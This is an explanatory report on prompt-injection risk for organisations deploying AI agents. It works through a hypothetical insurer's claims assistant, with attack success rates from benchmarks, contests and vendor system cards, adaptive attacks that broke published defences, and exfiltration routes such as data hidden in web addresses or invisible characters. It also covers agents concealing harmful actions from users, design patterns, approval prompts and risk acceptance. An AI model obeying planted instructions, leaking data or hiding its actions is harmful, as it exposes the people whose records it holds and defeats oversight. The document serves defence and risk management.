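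An attacker who learns from failure produces the opposite bias, because later attempts are better than the first. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests of 15 models in which Cisco, which sells security products, compared single messages with whole conversations. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in about 18% of single messages and 73% of conversations. The success rate against Amazon's Nova models was lower in conversations than in single messages, so the two tests ranked the models differently. Most of the attacks tried to talk a model out of a refusal, and the attacker reads every reply in such attempts. A stranger who emails the insurer normally sees no reply unless the attack works, and so learns more slowly.

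An operator's own risk can be far above or below the average. The insurer has one assistant with one set of tools, and if that combination is weak, an attacker may succeed within the first few emails. Customers of the same vendor also tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Zou reports that between 15% and 50% of successful attacks also worked on other models, and the share is probably higher between two copies of the same product. An attacker who finds a working email can therefore send it to every insurer that uses the assistant.

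### Defences against an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on fixed and adaptive testing. It describes attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks all work in a loop. The attacker tries a text, observes how the system responds, scores the result and uses the score to write the next text. One version trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. Another is a genetic search, which keeps the most successful texts and has a language model produce variations on them. A third calculates which changes to the text should move the model towards the attacker's goal, but they found this method unreliable. They also held an online contest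 in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

The table gives the automated results. Each figure, except the one for Data Sentinel, is the share of test cases in which the attacker reached its goal after searching.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
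| | RPO (jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training against known attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Filters that look for attacks | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

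The fixed attacks supplied with AgentDojo, by contrast, had success rates as low as 1% against the two prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, the genetic search succeeded in 69% and the human contestants in all of them, although a scenario counted as broken by the humans if any one contestant succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a working attack existed, not how hard it would be to find, so these results don't mean that 95% of malicious emails would get past such a defence. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and for the filters they also gave the attacker the detector's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely see. Their description of spotlighting matches the delimiter version, which Hines and colleagues had themselves advised against, so datamarking or encoding might have resisted the attacks better. None of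 the 12 defences was a design like CaMeL, in which ordinary software decides what the model may do.

The paper is still strong evidence against relying on a low attack success rate from a fixed test. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write it, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of the industry's defences. One of the broken filters, Model Armor, is a Google product. Nasr and colleagues see some use for filters, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

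Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes experiments by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden, who trained small models to resist attacks generated by two automated tools. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection was more vulnerable to new attacks, which at worst hijacked it in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers suggest that the more prolific tool had mostly reworded a few tricks. This is a reason not to judge a product's security by the number of attacks its vendor says it has survived.

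The researchers then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request. After this, standard attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Adaptive attackers, which rewrote their text about 250 times, succeeded on up to 10% of the same 40 tasks. These results are much better than those in the table, but the tests used small models, and the adaptive rate was still much higher than the standard one.

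### The newest system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results from Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which replays attacks that people devised in its contests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, two months before Opus 5.5. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, gives OpenAI's results.

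| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan: 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios | Chance of at least one success per scenario: 0.2% in one attempt, 2.0% in 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Gray Swan: 1,810 attacks | Chance of at least one success per scenario: 8.5% in 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own automated attacker | 0.21% of attempts succeeded |
| Claude Opus 5, safeguards off | Anthropic's browser test | 3.70% of attempts succeeded |
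| Claude Opus 5, safeguards on | Anthropic's browser test | No success in 129 scenarios |

The fourfold difference in vulnerability between Astra and Opus 5 in the first two rows may partly reflect differences between the tests. OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol was included in both Gray Swan tests, and its rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The set of attacks had grown from 1,130 to 1,810 between the two, and the settings may also have differed. If Astra's rate rose in the same proportion as Sol's, it would have been about 6% on the earlier set. With this rough correction, Opus 5 is still ahead, but by a smaller margin.

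OpenAI's internal figure is even harder to compare. OpenAI reports a defender success rate of 99.79% for Astra, up from 96.23% for Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a drop by a factor of about 18, compared with a factor of three on Gray Swan's benchmark. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra with the same kind of automated attacker that it used for the test, an approach described in *GPT-Red* (2026). Contestants who had never seen that training may well have tried attacks it didn't cover.

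Vendors also change their tests. VentureBeat pointed out that for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported only resistance to known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. OpenAI has since dropped that test because its recent models score too close to the maximum. That is a good reason, but customers can no longer track progress from one model to the next. Comparisons are usually sound only within one system card, where the vendor has run the old and new models through the same test, and not between vendors' cards, even when both name the same benchmark.

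A result of zero successful attacks is the one most likely to mislead. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on 129 scenarios in which no attack succeeded, but the model had safeguards in place. Without them, attacks succeeded at a rate of 3.70%, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). That rate is presumably per attempt, since no whole number of the 129 scenarios comes to 3.70%. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.8 had already recorded a zero on the same number of environments with safeguards on and thinking off, though attackers hijacked it in 31.5% of attempts with safeguards off and thinking on.

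If attackers could break a share *p* of all similar scenarios, the chance that a random sample of 129 would include none they could break is (1 − *p*)^129. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 2.3%. Finding none in 129 is therefore good evidence that the true share is below about 2.3%, but not that it is zero.

A measured success rate applies only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's automatic approval mode on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and the firm reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Johann Rehberger, who had earlier tested Antigravity, then designed an attack specifically for that mode and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. Both results can be accurate, because an attacker needs only one method that the test left out.

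### Tests from outside the vendors

The UK government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, worked with Gray Swan and several AI companies on a contest in indirect prompt injection. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, an average of almost 600 per person, and that every model failed at least once.

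Contestants had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. The second condition makes the result more relevant to the insurer, whose claims handlers might otherwise hope to notice an attack in time. NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, values such contests because participants develop new attacks against current systems, which a fixed benchmark can't do. The contest wasn't fully independent of the vendors, since staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the resulting paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). But the companies would have had little reason to invent the finding that all the models could be attacked successfully.

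In December 2026, Gray Swan began publishing its own comparison of models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. They compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which customers can download and run themselves, 94.3% of the time. Because a single organisation tested all the models, this comparison is more useful to a buyer than figures from separate system cards. Details of the test could explain the gap between 2.3% and 2.5%, but are unlikely to explain the gap between 2.3% and 94.3%.

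Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also reports that in a November contest, between 0.3% and 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The contest included jailbreaks, so its success rates reflect more than the risk from a stranger's email.

Gray Swan also has a stake in the results. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among Gray Swan's security customers, and says that the company's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan (2026) responds that it funds its public evaluations itself, controls the findings and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. The results show no obvious favouritism, since a Google model came first for prompt injection and Nvidia's came last, although Nvidia had helped Gray Swan develop other benchmarks.

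The two system cards, the government contest and the public tracker all draw on Gray Swan's community of attackers. If those people overlook a type of attack, all their figures will omit it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that vendors can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from looking for gaps.

Other companies' benchmarks could help, although those companies make sales claims of their own. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, which are closer to an operator's work than short exercises are. PromptArmor, which sells assessments of AI vendors, calls it the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's figure of 2.5% for the same model contradicts this.

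### Attacks outside tests

A success rate measures the share of attempted attacks that work, but not how often attacks will be attempted. The available evidence on attack frequency is much weaker. Three kinds of evidence are easy to confuse: demonstrations, counts of detected attacks, and incidents in which a victim lost something.

Demonstrations make up most of the public record on the products described so far. None of the attacks by LayerX, Wiz, Mindgard or OpenAI's automated attacker involved a criminal or a customer who lost data. Demonstrations prove that an attack is possible and may lead to a fix, but the number of demonstrations in a year is a better measure of how many researchers are looking for flaws than of how many criminals are exploiting them.

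Even a very large number of detected injection attempts is weak evidence of how often real attacks succeed. About 800 participants in Pangea's contest made nearly 330,000 injection attempts in a month, none of them against a real business. A security company that counts suspicious texts in its customers' traffic will also include researchers' tests, jokes, job applicants' tricks and false alarms. Even a correct detection shows only that someone tried. Estimating how often attacks succeed would also require knowing how many agents read the text, how many followed its instructions and what they were able to do.

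Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts on its own platform containing text meant to mislead the language models that check for malicious code. Cloudflare doesn't report any resulting loss. It then tested seven models on 100 scripts that it knew were malicious or abusive. With the most susceptible model, as few as 20 misleading comments reduced detection from 90% to 67%. When a file was larger than 3 megabytes, the models caught only 12% to 18% of the malicious scripts whatever the comments said, so attackers could evade detection more effectively by padding their code than by adding misleading comments. The experiment didn't measure how often the real attackers succeeded.

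An incident should count as a documented loss from prompt injection only if there is evidence that planted text steered a model and that this harmed someone. How the attacker got in also matters. Suppose a software company leaves a publishing key exposed, and a thief uses it to release an update that tells customers' coding agents to search for passwords. The customers' losses are real, but counting this as a prompt injection incident would exaggerate what the injection contributed, because the attack began with a misconfiguration and the thief could have put ordinary malicious code in the same update.

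By this standard, neither Cloudflare's report nor the vendor disputes over Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Antigravity document a loss, but this is weak evidence that losses are rare. An assistant uses the same tool and permissions to send a file to a stranger as to a garage, so the insurer's logs may contain nothing unusual. Agents can also hide their actions from the user, as the government-backed contest showed. A company that discovers a theft may have no duty to publish the cause. An operator can find a reasonable estimate of *p* for some products, but it therefore has little basis for estimating *k*, the number of attempts it will face, and it needs both to calculate an expected loss.

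## How operators can treat the remaining risk

An operator has to decide whether to use the product, and on what terms, even if it knows only roughly how often attacks succeed and not how many to expect. Risk managers usually list four options: avoid the risk, reduce it, transfer its cost to someone else, or accept it. With an ordinary software flaw, the treatment may only have to last until a patch arrives. A company might switch off a vulnerable feature for three weeks, for example. Prompt injection has no such end date, which changes what each option requires.

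| Treatment | What it requires when no patch will come | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | A permanent alternative way of doing the work | Staff approve claim payments without the assistant |
| Reduce | Money and people to run and retest the safeguards for as long as the product is in use | The assistant can open only the file of the customer whose claim is open |
| Transfer | A contract under which someone else bears part of the financial loss | A cyber insurance policy pays for notifying customers after a leak |
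| Accept | A named person with the authority to take the risk, and a date for reconsidering it | The head of claims accepts occasional false summaries |

Most operators will need several of these treatments at once. Transferring the risk is the most limited, because a payment can't undo a leak of a customer's medical history.

### Tasks that cannot tolerate the risk

The NCSC's rule for avoiding risk is that a system may be a poor use for a language model if it cannot tolerate the remaining risk. An operator can apply this rule by following David C's other advice, to assume that an attacker has direct access to the model's tools. The insurer would check what an attacker could do with each of the assistant's tools. An attacker who could draft replies would be a nuisance, but one who could approve payments could empty an account. The insurer should therefore keep the payment-approval tool away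 from the assistant, even if it uses the assistant for everything else.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, suggests a similar measure, an agent's "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision. This effect is much more serious for an assistant that can pay a claim alone than for one that prepares the payment for a second person to release, although both read the same emails. OpenAI also warns that a check on sending doesn't undo the reading of sensitive data, since the data may leave by another route.

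Government advice is more cautious. In May 2026, security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate summarises the guidance as advice to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. The agencies also want organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, agents should ideally handle only non-sensitive work.

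Taken literally, that advice would rule out the insurer's assistant, because claims files contain medical details. An insurer that goes ahead anyway should be able to explain why it is departing from the advice. It could use a test from the guidance: in a sentence quoted by the AI company TinyFish, the agencies ask organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Staff can delete a bad draft and restore an altered record from a backup, but they can't recall a file that has reached a stranger. The insurer could therefore let the assistant draft and sort mail while reserving irreversible actions for people or for software with fixed rules.

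### Controls that do not depend on the model

For the tasks that remain, David C advises relying mainly on deterministic controls, safeguards that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. The oldest is least privilege, giving a program only the access its task needs. If the assistant's account can read claims but not edit them, the database will reject an injected command to change a payee's bank details. Operators often grant more access than they intend because they approve a whole service at once. OpenAI points out that searching a company's support tickets and changing them carry different risks, although one connection may allow both.

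A stricter version adjusts the assistant's access as it works. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should fall to that person's level, a rule David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Suppose a handler starts a session in which the assistant can search every customer's records. Once it opens an email from a policyholder, the surrounding software limits its access to what that policyholder is entitled to see, which is their own file. After an email from a stranger, it would have no access to records. The access must stay reduced for the rest of the session, because the email remains in the text that the model processes at each step. To search more widely again, the handler starts a new session without the email. The difficult part is identifying the sender, since attackers can forge addresses and take over real accounts.

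An assistant that uses the handler's login can do everything the handler can, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted. OpenAI recommends giving each agent its own identity and issuing short-lived credentials that each work for only one task and one system, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. Where a longer-lived credential is unavoidable, it recommends that separate software hold and use the credential outside the text the model can read, so that a prompt injection can't make the model reveal it.

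An outbound network limit restricts the addresses to which the agent's software can connect. It has to cover more than email because, as Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an assistant can also leak data by loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. The attacker gets the model to write the stolen data into the web address, and the server at that address records it when the request arrives. A list of approved addresses doesn't prevent this if an attacker can use one of them, as Google found when Antigravity's default list included a public service for recording requests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel, the Pillar Security researcher, similarly said that a list of approved commands made some attacks easier because the agent already had permission to run everything the attack needed.

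Logs can reveal an attack before it succeeds. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine their text, so failed tool calls may be an early sign. If the assistant tries four times in a morning to open a file unrelated to the current claim, someone should look at the emails it has just read. OpenAI's minimum log includes who started the task, which agent ran it, the tool and destination, any approvals, and what changed. David C might also keep the model's full input and output, while OpenAI advises minimising sensitive content. Full logs make an investigation easier, but they would give the insurer a second store of medical details to protect.

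When something goes wrong, the operator has to both stop the agent and revoke its credentials. Stopping the agent may not disable a token it has already passed to another service, and revoking a credential may not stop a job that is already running. OpenAI recommends practising both before an agent gets broad autonomy, with drills that include an attempted transfer of sensitive data. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate likewise called for mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents. The insurer's drill should include a day of handling claims without the assistant, because a company that can't work without it will hesitate to switch it off.

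OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits from advice that leaves much of this work to customers. But most of the controls are older than language models, and the government agencies also recommend many of them.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Running all these controls on every agent would be expensive, and some agents need them far more than others. Willison suggests looking for a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find something secret and send it out. The insurer's assistant has all three. A single connector can also have them, and Willison describes one for GitHub that could read problem reports from the public, open private projects and publish proposed changes. He writes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the agent's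 way of sending data out, but that they can't do this for customers who combine tools from different sources themselves.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's observation into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
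- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

C is broader than Willison's third property because "change state" covers actions such as deleting a record or making a payment. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval.

Meta describes a hypothetical email assistant much like the insurer's. It could avoid A by reading mail only from trusted senders, avoid B by running in a test environment without real data, or restrict C by writing only to trusted recipients or having a person check each new message. The first two options would make the claims assistant useless, because claimants are mostly strangers and their files are sensitive. The insurer would therefore have to restrict C. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For instance, it could research a question on the web without access to private data, then permanently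 lose its outside connection before opening internal systems.

Fogel, who contributes to the security project OWASP, accepts both ideas as useful heuristics for limiting damage. His objection is that research has already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present. Infosecurity Magazine's report of his talk doesn't name the research, but it is easy to construct examples for each pair:

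- With A and B, a planted instruction can produce a false summary that leads a handler to pay a bogus claim.
- With A and C, an assistant that holds no private data can still send fraudulent payment requests from the insurer's real address.
- With B and C, everything depends on the inputs really being trustworthy. An attacker who takes over a trusted garage's mailbox can add hostile text without anyone noticing that A has returned.

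Meta promises only that its rule will avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection, and says that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's replies. But its diagram labels every pair of properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Operators can use the rule to quickly find the agents that most need stronger controls, but an agent that satisfies it may still be able to do serious harm.

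### Six designs that constrain an agent

Operators and vendors can also limit what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text, so that the text cannot trigger any consequential action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes six ways to do this.

| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open or gives up |
|---|---|---|
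| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can't handle requests outside the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted data | Planted text can't add an action but can alter the contents of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | An attacker can falsify the answer about their own document |
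| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads the untrusted text | An attacker can falsify what the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models, as in CaMeL | Planted text can still alter the data that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the model's input before the model writes its reply | The reply can't take account of details that the software removed |

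In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss, so a hostile calendar entry can't make it email the attacker as well.

Replies are harder to protect because the attacker may be the recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hidden instruction that makes the assistant look for extra sensitive information and encode it in the reply in invisible characters. The data leaks even though the assistant's plan is unchanged and the reply goes to the recipient the user chose. A dual LLM doesn't fully solve this if the model that drafts the reply has access to the sensitive information. The insurer would also have to restrict what that model receives, for example by giving it only the claimant's own file.

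The paper argues that an email assistant could use plan-then-execute or a dual LLM without becoming less useful for most tasks, since emails should rarely determine which actions it takes. That may be optimistic, given that CaMeL completed fewer than a third of AgentDojo's tasks in SecureClaw's rerun. The paper is more convincing in its broader advice to combine patterns and build agents for specific jobs, which it bases on the view that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

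An insurer that buys a finished product usually can't choose the pattern, but it can ask the vendor which one the product uses and what an attacker can still change by planting text. It can also buy a narrower product, such as an assistant that only acknowledges claims and requests missing documents. That assistant could work from a fixed list of actions, but one meant to manage the whole inbox could not.

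### What Lockdown Mode gives up

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a ready-made restriction of this kind for ChatGPT customers. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, and on 4 June began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. The personal accounts include free ones, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection*.

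The mode tries to stop data from leaving. It doesn't try to keep injections out. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the company's help page, lists the changes:

- ChatGPT's agent mode and its deep research feature stop working.
- Web browsing uses only cached pages, which are copies stored earlier, so search results may be old or missing.
- ChatGPT can't download files for analysis and may not display images in ordinary replies.
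- Users can't let code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space, connect to the network.
- On personal and self-service business accounts, the mode also blocks live access to outside services, and actions in connected apps, where they conflict with its protections.

For example, the limit on browsing stops live requests from leaving OpenAI's network. An injection might still tell ChatGPT to put a secret into a web address, but the attacker's server would not receive it.

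Users can still upload files, generate images, share conversations and use ChatGPT's memory. A hostile instruction in an uploaded file or a cached page can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this and says it can't guarantee that no data will leak, because data may get out through apps that remain on, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

Companies have to do more themselves, because Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every connected app in a workspace that an employer manages. Administrators decide which apps and actions stay available. OpenAI advises them to allow an action, even in a trusted app, only if they are sure an attacker can't see its effects. Sending email to claimants fails that test, because the attacker may be a claimant. If the insurer ran its assistant in ChatGPT, it would have to give up automatic replies or reopen one of the routes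 the mode is meant to close. The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, so a company whose developers use Codex needs separate limits there.

Someone with a personal or self-service business account can turn the mode off for a single chat from a menu. This makes the restrictions less inconvenient, but people will be most tempted to turn the mode off when a task needs outside access, which may be when the protection matters most.

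OpenAI originally described the mode as suited to a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. On its help page, it now describes the mode as for people and organisations that handle sensitive data. The later description is better because a junior claims handler may see more medical records than the chief executive.

### How reliable approval prompts are

Many of these approaches eventually rely on a person. Meta's rule calls for supervision when an agent has all three properties, and CaMeL can prompt the user about an action its rules don't allow. An approval prompt stops an attack only if it describes the action accurately, and the user reads it and recognises that something is wrong.

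Wiz's tests of coding assistants showed that an approval prompt can be inaccurate, since some products asked for permission to edit a harmless-looking file while writing to a different one. Even an accurate prompt may not help. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that many users can't interpret a computer command, and that even a vigilant reader could miss data encoded in invisible characters. They also expect an email to be easier to review on a desktop screen than through a voice assistant.

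There is much less evidence on how often people catch a bad request they can recognise. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that users who find requests annoying may not read them, citing research on mental fatigue and a 2017 study of app privacy notifications by Micallef and colleagues. Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Neither source gives an error rate for people supervising agents. Claims handlers might do better than app users because they check correspondence for a living, but this is a guess.

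Checking approval requests is hard for anyone because attacks are so rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the insurer's handlers receive 6,000 requests a year and an attacker is behind three of them. Handlers who approve everything unread make the right decision 99.95% of the time. Their habit does no harm until one of the three arrives, and even then they may never learn of the mistake.

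Operators can make reviewers' work easier by asking for approval less often. If ordinary software allows routine replies and blocks clearly forbidden ones, people need to judge only the unusual cases. For those, OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. "Send the file of customer 4471 to an address we have never used" is much easier to judge than "Allow email access?" The insurer can also test its reviewers by adding harmless requests that they should refuse. If they refused 28 out of 40, the insurer could roughly estimate that approval stops 70% of such attacks, instead of assuming that people catch everything.

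Some vendors are moving away from frequent approval prompts. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Anthropic has made Claude Code's auto mode, which approves many actions without asking the user, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Rehberger's attack succeeded in this mode in most of a small number of runs. An operator that relies on human approval as one of its safeguards should therefore check that an update hasn't removed it.

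### The email assistant in numbers

A simple calculation can help the insurer decide which controls are worth their cost. All the figures here are invented. Suppose that the claims inbox receives 200 hostile messages a year, and that each has a 1% chance of making the assistant send a customer's file to the attacker. Each leak costs the insurer $50,000 in investigation, notices and compensation. The insurer should expect two leaks a year, and the expected annual loss is

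200 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $100,000.

The number of leaks will vary from year to year. If the messages were independent, the chance of a year without any leak would be 0.99^200, or about 13%. In practice, an attacker who finds a working email can reuse it, so the insurer might have several quiet years and then ten leaks in a month.

Now suppose the insurer blocks the assistant from sending anything. It can still write drafts, but a handler has to send them. The model is no better at ignoring planted instructions, so attackers still steer it twice a year, usually to produce a false summary that costs $5,000 to put right. In one case out of ten, the handler sends a draft with stolen data hidden in it, which costs the full $50,000. The expected annual loss is now

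2 × (0.9 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $50,000) = $19,000.

The block also takes up staff time. If handlers send 24,000 messages a year and spend an extra 30 seconds on each, that adds 200 hours, or $8,000 at $40 an hour. The total is $27,000, so the block saves the insurer $73,000 a year.

The 200 hostile messages a year is the least certain figure in this calculation, but the insurer doesn't need to know it precisely. With only 20 a year, the expected cost would be $10,000 without the block and $9,900 with it, including staff time. Blocking is worthwhile if the insurer expects more than about 20 hostile messages a year and the other figures are roughly right.

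The average is a much poorer guide when one possible loss is enormous. In the earlier example of the assistant that can send email, if one in every 1,000 successful attacks exposed the entire customer database, at a cost of $20 million, the insurer's expected annual loss would rise from $100,000 to about $140,000. The insurer would have no such loss in roughly 499 years out of 500, and would lose $20 million in the other. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such loss is about 2%. If losing $10 million would bankrupt the insurer, it has about a 2% risk of bankruptcy over that period, which can't be seen from the average alone.

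The figure of one in 1,000 is also impossible to check. With two successful attacks a year, the insurer would see one catastrophe every 500 years on average. If the true figure were one in 100, the expected annual loss would be about $499,000, and the insurer probably wouldn't discover the error from its own experience.

Making the catastrophe impossible is better than estimating its probability more carefully. If the database limits the assistant to 50 files a day, no single email can extract all of them, whatever the model does. The insurer should set that limit based on the largest loss it could survive, then use the averages to choose controls for smaller losses. Insurance can help with a rare loss that remains too large to bear, if the policy covers it.

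### What an acceptance record should hold

The insurer still has some risk to accept after avoiding, reducing and transferring what it can. If it accepts that risk just by continuing to use the product, nobody has decided that the risk is tolerable or agreed to reconsider it. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note on the government guidance, advises organisations to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". A law firm has an obvious interest in giving such advice, but a written record also helps whoever runs the system after the original decision-makers have moved on.

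The record below is for the insurer's assistant after the insurer has blocked automatic sending and applied the search limit from the vendor's specimen notice. The details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of claims, who can order the assistant switched off at any time |
| Risk accepted | Planted text may produce a false summary or a misleading draft. Expected cost, including staff time, is $27,000 a year. |
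| Evidence | In the vendor's September 2026 tests with the safe settings on, attackers obtained another customer's file in 0 of 200 scenarios and produced a false summary in 18 of 200. The insurer's own reviewers refused 28 of 40 test requests. |
| Conditions | The assistant can't send messages. It can open only the current claimant's file, and no more than 50 files a day. Handlers read the original email before approving a large payment. |
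| Expiry | 31 January 2027, shortly after the vendor's next review of its notice |
| Triggers for earlier review | A new model or tool, wider access to data, a change to the approval settings, a successful attack, or a sharp rise in failed tool calls |

The risk's owner should be the person whose department benefits from the assistant and who would answer for a loss. An engineer can report that the search limit works, but shouldn't have to decide how many false summaries the claims department can tolerate. David C stresses that risk owners need to understand that no product will remove the risk.

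The evidence should include its limits. A result of 0 out of 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, even for attacks like those in the test. The insurer also has to check that the tests used the same settings as its own installation. The $27,000 estimate is cautious in that it leaves out the search limit, but it still depends on a guess about the number of hostile messages.

Conditions are worth recording only if the insurer can tell when they stop being true. Software can check the sending block and the file limit every day and alert the owner if someone changes them. The instruction to read original emails is harder to enforce, so the insurer would need to sample large payments and ask how the handler verified them. If a condition fails, the owner's acceptance should lapse at once, because the risk is no longer the one they agreed to.

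OpenAI's guide calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. Changes by the vendor also warrant a review. For example, a new model may resist prompt injection better on average but still fail against an attack that the old one withstood.

If nobody renews the risk acceptance by its expiry date of 31 January, the assistant should lose access to customer records until someone does. Otherwise a busy manager can extend the risk indefinitely by ignoring a reminder. But even a careful owner can accept only the insurer's share of the loss. The policyholders whose files are in the database would bear some of the harm from a leak, and they have not been asked to accept that risk.

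## How responsibility is divided by custom and contract

If a stranger's email makes an insurer's AI claims assistant leak a policyholder's file, the insurer can blame the vendor for selling a model that follows instructions from strangers, and the vendor can blame the insurer for giving the model access to every customer's file. Who has to deal with the problem and who pays for it depend largely on how the industry usually divides security work and on what their contract says.

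### The cloud model

The usual division of responsibility comes from cloud computing, in which companies rent computers or software from a provider. In *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that it is responsible for security "of the cloud" and the customer is responsible for security "in the cloud". Such a written division is called a shared responsibility model.

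The more a customer rents, the more the provider secures. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* sets out the usual stages:

- **Infrastructure as a service:** the customer rents machines. The provider secures the building, network hardware and host computers, and the customer secures the operating system, applications and data.
- **Platform as a service:** the provider also looks after the operating system. The customer secures the code it writes and runs there.
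- **Software as a service:** the customer rents a finished application. It still controls who can use the application, what data goes in and how the settings are configured.

This works fairly well because each side can, in principle, finish its part. The provider can patch its servers, and the customer can close a storage folder it left open to the public.

Google Cloud argues that the shared responsibility model doesn't do enough for customers. They have to understand every service they rent, and most cloud breaches result from customers' misconfigurations. Google Cloud also admits that the provider's and customer's duties are hard to separate during an incident. It proposes "shared fate" instead, in which the provider supplies secure default settings and helps customers keep them. The slogan is partly marketing, but the criticism is fair because customers may not be able to carry out the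 duties the model assigns them.

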